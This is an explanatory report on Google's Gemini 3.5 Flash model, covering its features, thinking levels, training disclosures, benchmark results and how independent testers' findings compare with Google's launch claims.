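# Gemini 3.5 Flash: capabilities, benchmarks and use as Google's default model

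## What is Gemini 3.5 Flash?

Gemini 3.5 Flash was a large language model that Google released on 19 May 2026 at Google I/O, its annual developer conference. It accepted text, images, audio, video and PDF files and produced text. Google aimed it mainly at writing software and carrying out multi-step tasks. On the day of its release, Google made it the default model in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers in conversation instead of listing links. Google has since replaced it, first with Gemini 3.6 Flash, which the changelog site Tech Dev Notes (2026) recorded as the primary Flash model in Google's documentation from 21 July 2026.

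### Tokens, reasoning and thinking levels

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Developers who use a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, pay by the token. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) used a one-line request to ask the model for code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. The request was 11 tokens long, and the output was 14,403.

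Gemini 3.5 Flash is a reasoning model, which means it writes intermediate reasoning tokens before its answer. Google charges for these tokens as output, and there can be many that the user never sees. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives the example of a farmer whose chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs in total. Without reasoning, a model must give the number of each animal immediately. A reasoning model can first write that 35 chickens would have 70 legs and that the remaining 24 legs must belong to rabbits, at two extra legs each, so the farmer has 12 rabbits and 23 chickens.

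Reasoning makes responses slower and more expensive, so Google let developers control the amount with a setting called the thinking level. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* recommended "minimal" for chat and quick factual answers, "low" for coding and agent tasks with few steps, "medium" for most work, including complex code, and "high" for hard mathematics and the most difficult tasks. The "minimal" setting did not guarantee that reasoning was off. Google also changed the default from "high", used in the Gemini 3 Flash preview, to "medium", which it described as faster and cheaper. Test scores obtained at "high" therefore come from a slower and more expensive configuration than the default.

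### Agents, subagents and harnesses

An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results until a task is done. The model only outputs text, so it needs software called a harness to turn that text into action and to give it tools, memory and instructions. Google calls its harness Antigravity and uses the same name for the development platform built on it.

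Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test. The model writes a function call, which is a structured request to run a named tool, here the test runner. The harness runs the tests and returns the error message. The model reads it, then calls tools to open the faulty file, change a line and rerun the tests. If the tests still fail, the loop repeats; otherwise the model writes a short report and the loop ends.

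In such a loop, Google required exactly one response for every function call, with a matching name and identifier, and warned that a mismatch usually led the model to return an empty reply. At higher thinking levels, the model tended to use more tools to explore and check its work. Google advised developers whose agents called tools too often to lower the thinking level first and, if that failed, to set a limit on the number of calls in the instructions.

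A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps, often over hours. One way to manage it is to divide it among subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 3.5*, included several demonstrations with more than one agent. In one, a builder and a player worked in a loop to develop a game. In another, two agents coded a playable game in six hours from the research paper on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself board games.

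Gemini 3.5 Flash can use its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, a feature Google calls thought preservation. A model keeps nothing between requests, so the software has to supply the conversation so far each time. Google's service used to remove the model's earlier reasoning from that history, so the model could see its previous answers but not the reasoning behind them. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the reasoning stays in the history. If the model rules out one cause of a bug in the first turn, its reasons are still available in the third.

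Google's newer Interactions API preserved the model's reasoning automatically. With the older GenerateContent API, developers had to send back the full, unmodified history, including "thought signatures", which are encrypted representations of the model's reasoning. Google's own programming kits handled this step. Google Cloud warned that sending only part of the context could degrade performance. According to Google, preserving the reasoning improved results on tasks such as repeated debugging and code refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), but it could also increase token use because the model had to read the preserved reasoning.

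### Google's tiers and the model's ancestry

Google offered its general-purpose Gemini models in three tiers, and Google Cloud recommended that developers combine them in a single agent system. Pro would make the overall plan, Flash would carry out most of the steps, and Flash-Lite would handle simple work in bulk.

| Tier | Model compared in the guide | Release stage | Default thinking level | Recommended work |
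|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Preview | High | Planning, difficult coding, critical decisions |
| Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | General availability | Medium | Execution, tool calls, intermediate reasoning |
| Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | General availability | Minimal | Sorting requests, extracting data, tagging |

All three had the same input and output token limits, so developers choosing between them traded depth of reasoning against speed and cost. The newsletter The Batch, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* (2026), observed that Google had introduced Flash as a smaller, faster tier, but that this release was a mid-tier model, closer to Anthropic's Sonnet than to the lighter Haiku. The price of Flash had risen accordingly.

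The ancestry of these models branches, although their version numbers run in sequence from 3 to 3.1 to 3.5. Gemini 3 Pro was released in November 2025. Its model card, a document setting out a model's basic properties, test results and limitations, describes it as a new model and not a modification of an earlier one (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, 2025). Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, derived both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from it. Gemini 3 Flash was released in December 2025, according to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026, and *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (Google DeepMind, 2026) presents it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks at that date.

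Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), states that the model is based on Gemini 3 Flash and does not mention Gemini 3.1 Pro as a predecessor. Google's comparison of the new model with 3.1 Pro was therefore between models from separate branches, and the Pro tier is meant for harder work. Google did not specify what "based on" means. It could have trained the older model further, or trained a new model on the older one's output.

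### Specification

*Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Google's developer page for the model, listed exact limits of 1,048,576 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens. Google often rounded these to 1 million and 64,000 or 65,000. The input limit, also known as the context window, covers everything the model takes into account at once: instructions, documents, the earlier conversation and tool results. An agent's own history can fill a good part of it during a long task.

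The model could output only text, not images or audio, and it did not work with Google's Live API, the interface for real-time conversation. It could still produce web pages, animations and drawings, such as Willison's pelican, by writing code for them. It could also use Google Search and Google Maps, search files, run code, read web pages from their addresses and call functions that developers defined.

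Willison noted that Gemini 3.5 Flash launched without computer use, in which a model operates a screen much as a person would with a mouse and keyboard. Google added this feature as a public preview on 24 June 2026, with support for browsers, mobile devices and desktops, according to its release notes as copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

Gemini 3.5 Flash's knowledge cut-off was January 2025, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's and sixteen months before its own release. It had no reliable knowledge of anything later from its training, and Google told developers to connect it to Search for more recent information.

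Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash directly into general availability, without the usual preview stage, meaning Google considered it stable and ready for large-scale production use. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still in preview at the time, so a business that wanted a stable model from this generation had a reason to choose 3.5 Flash regardless of its test scores.

### What Google disclosed and what it withheld

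Google published little about how it made Gemini 3.5 Flash. For architecture, training data and hardware, the model card refers to the Gemini 3 Flash card, which relies on the Gemini 3 Pro card for architecture and data. Most of the technical description of 3.5 Flash was therefore written for a model released six months earlier.

According to that account, the design is a sparse mixture of experts. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and learns to send each token to only some of them. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the model can have many more of them than it uses on any one token. This limits the computation per token.

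Google DeepMind also reports that it trained Gemini 3 Pro partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that leads to good results. This stage included data on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. The wider training data came from public datasets, web crawling, commercial licenses, users of Google products, Google's business operations and staff, and AI-generated content. Google trained the model on Tensor Processing Units, chips it designs for this purpose.

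The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists Gemini 3.5 Flash in the "Gemini 3 Pro family". In it, Google confirms that it trained on user chats with the Gemini apps and used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data. Providers have to report the size of their training data only in broad bands. According to Maynard's *EU AI Act*, which compares several companies' filings, Google reported the highest band for Gemini 3 Pro's text data, more than 10 trillion tokens. Google names no domains when asked for the most relevant ones, and refers instead to educational, government, legal and research websites.

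The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin gave the Gemini 3 Pro summary a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness in *GPAI Training Transparency*. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, it also criticized Google for covering a broad family of models with a single document. OpenAI and Anthropic scored no higher on either measure, with a C+ and a D+ for GPT-5.5 and a C and a D+ for Claude Opus 4.7. The highest marks went to much less prominent developers, such as the French company Pleias, which suggests that fuller disclosure is possible, though perhaps easier for a company with less to protect.

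*Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, in The Batch, lists the parameter count, the training data and methods, and the details of the architecture as undisclosed. The broad categories above do not identify the datasets or their proportions, or show how many experts the model had. Any figure for its size is an outside estimate. Google also did not say what it had changed between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. This omission makes the newer model's results harder to explain than the others do, because outsiders could measure the difference between the two models but could not tell whether it came from new data, more reinforcement learning, a larger network or something else.

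### The launch claims

Google called Gemini 3.5 Flash its strongest model yet for agents and coding, and claimed that it rivaled large flagship models on several dimensions. It reported that the model outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding through a command line), GDPval-AA (professional knowledge work) and MCP Atlas (workflows that use several tools), and that it led in understanding complex charts. Google also said the model produced output tokens four times as fast as other frontier models (the most capable available at the time). According to Google, it could greatly shorten work that had taken developers days or auditors weeks, often for less than half of what rival frontier models would charge, and could "reliably execute multi-step workflows" when used with Antigravity under supervision. Google also announced stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and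 in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and said the model mistakenly refused fewer harmless requests.

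## Do Google's benchmarks show it beating Gemini 3.1 Pro?

Gemini 3.5 Flash beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on most of Google's benchmarks. The model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has 14 rows of test results, and 13 of them include a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher on ten of these and lower on three. However, three of the ten leads are smaller than one percentage point, and Google's written claims were narrower than the count might suggest.

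Google DeepMind published the results below in May 2026. All are percentages except the GDPval-AA scores, which are Elo ratings from head-to-head comparisons of professional work.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76.2 | 58.0 | 70.3 | 66.1 | 78.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public set) | 55.1 | 49.6 | 54.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
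| MCP Atlas | 83.6 | 62.0 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 75.3 |
| Toolathlon | 56.5 | 49.4 | – | – | 55.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 78.4 | 65.1 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Finance Agent v2 | 57.9 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 51.5 | 51.8 |
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | 1656 | 1204 | 1314 | 1753 | 1769 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 84.2 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 82.1 | 84.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | 83.6 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 75.2 | 81.2 |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 24.5 | 36.2 |
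| MRCR v2, 128,000 tokens | 77.3 | 67.2 | 84.9 | 59.3 | 94.8 |
| MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | 26.6 | 22.1 | 26.3 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 40.2 | 33.7 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 41.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 72.1 | 33.6 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 84.6 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro only on Humanity's Last Exam (40.2% against 44.4%), ARC-AGI-2 (72.1% against 77.1%) and the shorter version of MRCR v2 (77.3% against 84.9%). These test academic knowledge, abstract puzzle-solving and recall from long texts, and none involves using tools to complete a task. That fits Google's recommendations for which tasks to give Pro and which to give Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash, the model it was based on, in all 14 rows.

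### The coding tests

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into an isolated computer. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, gives an example in which the model must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews, keep the file under 150 megabytes and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on a private set of reviews. Each task has a time limit, and the model gets credit only if its result passes every automated test.

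Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 on 6 May, thirteen days before Gemini 3.5 Flash came out, to repair 28 of its tasks. Some relied on outside software that had since changed. Others allowed too little time or memory for a valid solution, or had instructions that did not match the tests. For example, one task's instructions called for PostgreSQL code, but its tests required Spark SQL, a different system. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed their order. Scores on version 2.0 are therefore not directly comparable with scores on 2.1.

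In SWE-Bench Pro, the model receives an entire codebase, a description of a bug or missing feature, and a list of requirements, and must write the changes. The changes must make failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. Google used the public set, which has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) excludes edits of ten lines or fewer, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files. It uses projects whose licenses discourage companies from training on the code, to reduce the chance that a model has already seen the answers.

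### Tools, screens and office work

MCP Atlas tests whether a model can find and combine the right tools. It is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside services such as search engines and databases. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 36 live services and 220 tools. Requests never name the tools they require. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gets 15 tools on average and needs about four of them.

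A second AI model grades each answer against a list of factual claims. It gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0, and the answer passes if the average is at least 0.75. Only the final answer counts, so a model can take any route to it. Scale Labs, the research group at the data company Scale AI that runs the leaderboard, gives the example of a user who asks for the abstract of a paper on advertising and for details of their own most successful campaign. The correct answer had five claims. The model GLM 4.5 found the paper but not the campaign, so it scored 0.4 and failed.

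Toolathlon is smaller, with 108 tasks and 604 tools, and uses scripts to check the outcome in the live software instead of having a model judge the answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 56.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.6%, a lead of about one task. Google gave no score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this test can't be used to compare the two Gemini models.

OSWorld-Verified measures the share of tasks a model completes when it operates a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Google allowed at most 100 steps per task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.4%. Google published this result about a month before it offered developers the model's computer-use feature.

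Finance Agent v2, run by Vals AI, tests financial analysis and decision-making. Gemini 3.5 Flash had its largest lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro here, scoring 57.9% against 43.0%. It also beat every other model on the card by at least six points. The gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro is large partly because Pro did poorly, scoring barely higher than the older Gemini 3 Flash.

### Images, long texts and reasoning

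CharXiv Reasoning consists of questions about charts in scientific papers, which the model must answer by combining information from different parts of the figure. MMMU-Pro consists of university-level questions from many subjects, with images. Google averaged the scores from two versions, one with ten answer options and one in which the question is part of the image. The score on both benchmarks is the share of correct answers, and Google allowed no tools on either.

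In the original Blueprint-Bench, models had to turn photographs of an apartment into a floor plan. Google describes the second version as a test of agentic spatial reasoning, scored from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 33.6, just behind GPT-5.5, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.

MRCR v2 measures how well a model keeps track of a long conversation. The model must reproduce one of eight similar passages in the text, and is scored on how closely its output matches. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped from 77.3% on average for texts of up to 128,000 tokens to 26.6% for texts of a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell further, from 84.9% to 26.3%. Neither model could reliably pick out the right passage at a million tokens, the longest text it accepted.

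Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult academic questions written by specialists, and its score is the percentage a model answers correctly. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles. The model is given a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Its answer must match exactly. The nonprofit ARC Prize verified the ARC-AGI-2 results on a set of puzzles it does not publish.

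### Who ran each test

Google did not run all of these tests itself. Its separate methodology document, *Model Evaluation* (2026), gives the source of each score. The last column of the table below shows Gemini 3.5 Flash's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro in points.

| Benchmark | Who tested the two Gemini models | Source of the Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scores | Lead over 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | +342 (Elo) |
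| Finance Agent v2 | Vals AI | Vals AI | +14.9 |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | +7.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Google (3.5 Flash), Terminal-Bench (3.1 Pro) | Terminal-Bench | +5.9 |
| MCP Atlas | Scale AI | Scale AI | +5.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | Google | Google (Opus), OpenAI (GPT) | +3.1 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Google | Anthropic, OpenAI | +2.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Google | Anthropic, OpenAI | +0.9 |
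| CharXiv Reasoning | Google | Anthropic (Opus), Google (GPT) | +0.9 |
| MRCR v2, 1 million | Google | – | +0.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Google | Anthropic, OpenAI | −4.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | −5.0 |
| MRCR v2, 128,000 | Google | Google | −7.6 |
| Toolathlon | The benchmark's authors (3.5 Flash only) | OpenAI (GPT only) | – |

Outside organizations tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five benchmarks, and 3.5 Flash won four. Google tested both models on seven, and 3.5 Flash won five. All five of those wins were by 3.1 points or less, while almost all the large leads came from the outside tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore still comes out ahead if Google's results are excluded over concerns about bias.

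### Which leads are larger than the noise?

An agent run twice on the same test will usually get two different scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, an older relative of SWE-Bench Pro. Each agent's best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and a small early difference could lead to an entirely different solution. Turning off deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words did not remove the variation.

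Google reduced this problem on SWE-Bench Pro by averaging five runs, but 3.5 Flash's 0.9-point lead over 3.1 Pro is still too small to show that it is better. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is typical of what Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.95 points, roughly the size of the lead. Their agents used smaller, open models, so this is only a rough guide, but Google's models would have to vary far less between runs for the lead to be good evidence of a difference.

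The two Gemini models were effectively tied on this benchmark. The lead corresponds to about seven of the 731 tasks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that around 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated process with human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers identified 249. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the instructions, and others accepted incomplete solutions. OpenAI had earlier recommended SWE-Bench Pro to other developers but withdrew that advice.

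The same goes for the 0.9-point lead on CharXiv and the 0.3-point lead on MRCR v2 at a million tokens, for which Google published no margins of error. The leads on OSWorld-Verified and MMMU-Pro are probably real, but they are small.

The evidence from MCP Atlas is much better. Scale Labs gives Gemini 3.5 Flash 83.6%, plus or minus 2.3 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.2%, plus or minus 2.5, so the ranges do not overlap. The judge was a Google model, which could have biased the scores. Bandi and colleagues tested for this kind of bias by having three models from different companies grade 20 earlier models, and found that the choice of judge moved a model's score by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the highest scores overall, but that leniency would help both Gemini models, and the 5.4-point gap between them is larger than any shift the researchers found.

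Their study also suggests a possible source of the improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped too early in 42.8% of its failures on MCP Atlas, or about 9% of all tasks. A model that kept going could gain several points. This is a guess, because the study did not include Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it is consistent with Google's guidance that the model tended to use more tools at higher thinking levels.

Terminal-Bench is harder to judge because Google ran Gemini 3.5 Flash itself but took Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, 70.3% plus or minus 2.9 points, from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Vals AI tested both models and got 74.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is a lead of 3.4 points, or three tasks out of 89, compared with 5.9 points on Google's card.

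Google's set-up may have been slightly favorable. Its run gave Gemini 3 Flash 58.0%, while Vals AI measured 53.9% and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists 54.2%, both with the same harness as Google. But Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard has Gemini 3.1 Pro at 65.6%, which would make the lead larger than Google reported. Gemini 3.5 Flash was ahead in every version, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the baseline.

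Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 74.4% on the same leaderboard with the same harness. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.2%, only 1.8 points higher, which is well within the margin of error.

### Harnesses and reasoning settings

Google reported Terminal-Bench results only from Terminus 2, the benchmark's standard harness. This was a fair way to compare models, since they all ran in the same software, but it does not show how well each one performed in the harness its users were likely to use. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% in Terminus 2 and 83.4% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness. Changing the harness can even reverse the order of two models. Gemini 3 Pro scored about four points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in Terminus 2 but about four points lower in Google's Gemini CLI.

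Time limits can account for much of the difference. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its score by as much as 29.9 points, and that the gap closed when they allowed more time for each task. The model could solve the problems but had been running out of time. A time limit also favors a model that writes quickly. In Vals AI's tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash used almost four times as many tokens per task as Gemini 3.1 Pro and still finished slightly sooner.

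Scores also depend on the computing resources available to the agent. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of computing resources and found a gap of six points between the smallest and the largest. That is about the size of Gemini 3.5 Flash's lead on Google's card. Small increases in resources mainly prevented crashes, while larger ones let agents solve problems they otherwise could not.

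Google ran SWE-Bench Pro in an internal version of its Antigravity harness, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2%. The same model scored only 46.1% in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, where it ran in a simple harness called mini-swe-agent. That eight-point difference is about nine times Gemini 3.5 Flash's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's comparison of the two models is still reasonable because it ran both in Antigravity, but a developer using a different harness should not have expected either score.

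Google says it ran its models with "default sampling settings" but does not specify the thinking level. The default level is "medium" for Gemini 3.5 Flash and "high" for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Google kept these defaults, 3.5 Flash outscored 3.1 Pro at a lower thinking level. If Google raised 3.5 Flash to "high", developers who kept the default would probably have got worse results than the card shows. For MCP Atlas, Scale Labs tested both models at "high".

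### The comparison with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7

Gemini 3.5 Flash did less well against GPT-5.5, the strongest OpenAI model on the card, scoring higher on five benchmarks and lower on eight. Two of those five leads were negligible, at 0.1 points on CharXiv and one task on Toolathlon. Its clear leads were 8.3 points on MCP Atlas and 6.1 on Finance Agent v2. GPT-5.5 led by 12.5 points on ARC-AGI-2, 17.5 points on the shorter MRCR test and 113 Elo points on GDPval-AA.

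Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's flagship on the card, on eight benchmarks and lost on four. It led by ten points on Terminal-Bench and by 18 on the shorter MRCR test, but trailed by nine on SWE-Bench Pro and by 97 Elo points on GDPval-AA. Its lead on OSWorld-Verified was only 0.4 points. It beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, the mid-tier Anthropic model that The Batch considered its closer equivalent, on eight benchmarks and lost on two.

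These comparisons are weaker than the one with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unless it noted otherwise, Google used its rivals' published scores for their own models, at the highest reasoning setting for which results were available. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, each company tested its own model in its own way. Opus 4.7's nine-point lead there is about as large as the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores with the Antigravity and mini-swe-agent harnesses, so some of it could come from the harness. That isn't enough to dismiss the lead, since Google also had a strong incentive to choose a harness that suited its models.

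The leaderboards run by outsiders are a better basis for comparison. On the five that included all three companies' models (MCP Atlas, Finance Agent v2, GDPval-AA, Blueprint-Bench 2 and ARC-AGI-2), Gemini 3.5 Flash beat GPT-5.5 twice and Opus 4.7 three times. It was a serious competitor to both, very good at using tools but weaker at abstract reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken all three. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 87.6% in Vals AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests.

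### What Google claimed

Google's launch announcement claimed only that Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on "challenging coding and agentic benchmarks", and outside tests support all three of its examples. Outside organizations measured large leads on GDPval-AA and MCP Atlas. Vals AI also found a lead on Terminal-Bench, but it was a little over half the size of the one Google reported.

The claim is better supported for agentic tasks than for coding, because Finance Agent v2 also shows a lead, the widest percentage lead on the card. Of the card's two coding benchmarks, one shows a moderate lead of uncertain size and the other shows a tie. Google named only the first in its announcement.

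Google also described the model as "leading in multimodal understanding", citing its 84.2% on CharXiv, but GPT-5.5 scored 84.1% in Google's own test. MMMU-Pro would have been better evidence, because Gemini 3.5 Flash was 2.4 points ahead of the next best model on it.

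## What did independent tests find?

Independent testers found Gemini 3.5 Flash much better than Gemini 3 Flash and, overall, about as capable as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they disagreed about its coding. Its combined coding score from one company was ten points below 3.1 Pro's, while in other outside tests it matched or slightly beat 3.1 Pro. When it didn't know an answer, it guessed less often than Gemini 3 Flash, but still more than half the time.

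### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models and combines the results into a single score, the Intelligence Index. It runs the tests itself under the same conditions for every model, so its comparisons are more even than those in Google's table.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash came out, the index was at version 4.0, which had ten benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, that version gave equal weight to four categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. The table below lists the benchmarks with Gemini 3.5 Flash's results, most of which come from LLMBase, a site that republishes Artificial Analysis' figures.

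| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Professional knowledge work | 1656 (Elo) |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Technical support for a simulated phone customer | 95.3% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Difficult tasks through a command line | 40.9% |
| SciCode | Python code for scientific problems | 53.1% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning across about 100,000 tokens of documents | 69.3% |
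| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall and declining to guess | 23 (from −100 to 100) |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 76.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult academic questions | 41.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 92.2% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | – |

Google gave Artificial Analysis access to the model before its release. The company's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reported an index score of 55 at the "high" thinking level, nine points above Gemini 3 Flash. The largest gains were on the agentic tests and AA-Omniscience. The new model scored higher than xAI's Grok 4.3 (53) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (52), but lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro (57).

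Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored 55 at "medium", its default thinking level, according to a copy of the ranking in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). Developers who kept the default therefore lost almost nothing on this measure.

Artificial Analysis measured Gemini 3.5 Flash at 41.0% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, close to the 40.2% Google reported on the full set. On MMMU-Pro, which is not part of the index, the model scored 84%, the highest Artificial Analysis had recorded. That supports Google's claim to lead in understanding images, although its older Gemini 3.1 Pro was only slightly behind at 82%.

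### Fifth, seventh or eighth?

Published accounts differ on the model's rank on the index. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* put it fifth or seventh, depending on how reasoning settings were counted. The agency Digital Applied (2026) put it eighth on 25 May, as did lmlearning.cn on 31 May. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) listed it seventh on 7 June.

These figures are compatible because they come from different lists. On 31 May, the models ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash at lmlearning.cn were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GPT-5.5, which took three places because it was listed at three reasoning settings. Opus 4.8 had joined the ranking only at the end of May. Without it, Gemini 3.5 Flash would have been seventh, and also counting GPT-5.5 only once would have put it fifth. MEO Advisors counted each model once, but its list included Opus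 4.8 and GPT-5.4, an older model that lmlearning.cn left out.

Less than two points separated fourth place from seventh. MEO Advisors gives scores of 57.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 56.8 for GPT-5.4, 56.6 for Qwen 3.7 Max and 55.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Why a later version gives it 50

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of the index on 16 June, four weeks after the launch. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 50 on it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026). The lower score reflects changes to the index rather than a decline in the model. The company replaced τ²-Bench Telecom, on which Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 95.3%, with a harder banking test. It also dropped IFBench, because the test no longer distinguished between the best models, and raised the weight of agentic tasks from 25% to 34%.

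A further update in August introduced new grading models and a revised banking test, which Artificial Analysis said raised scores slightly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B* gives Gemini 3.5 Flash a score of 52 on this version. The scores of 55, 50 and 52 are therefore all for the same model, and scores for different models should be compared only within the same version.

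Gemini 3.1 Pro led Gemini 3.5 Flash by two points on version 4.0 but trailed it by four on version 4.1, 46 to 50. The overall ranking depended on the choice of tests and how much weight they gave to agentic work, where Gemini 3.5 Flash was stronger.

### The conflict over coding

Artificial Analysis also published a Coding Index, which combined Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 45, below Claude Opus 4.7 (53), Gemini 3.1 Pro (55) and GPT-5.5 (59), according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash follows Anthropic and OpenAI*, which called programming a weak spot of the new model. Google's own table, however, showed it ahead of 3.1 Pro on both coding tests.

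| Test | Tester | Harness | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Artificial Analysis | Terminus 2 | 40.9% | 53.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Vals AI | Terminus 2 | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Vals AI | Terminus 2 | 74.2% | 70.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Google (3.5 Flash), Terminal-Bench (3.1 Pro) | Terminus 2 | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Google | Antigravity | 55.1% | 54.2% |
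| SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI | Inspect | 79% | 76% |

Most of the ten-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the Coding Index comes from Terminal-Bench Hard. Flash's score of 45.0 matches a weighting in which Terminal-Bench Hard counts twice as much as SciCode. MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026) lists 3.1 Pro at 53.8% on that test, and under this weighting its lead there accounts for between eight and nine points of the gap. The same weighting implies that 3.1 Pro scored between 56% and 59% on SciCode, three to six points higher than Flash.

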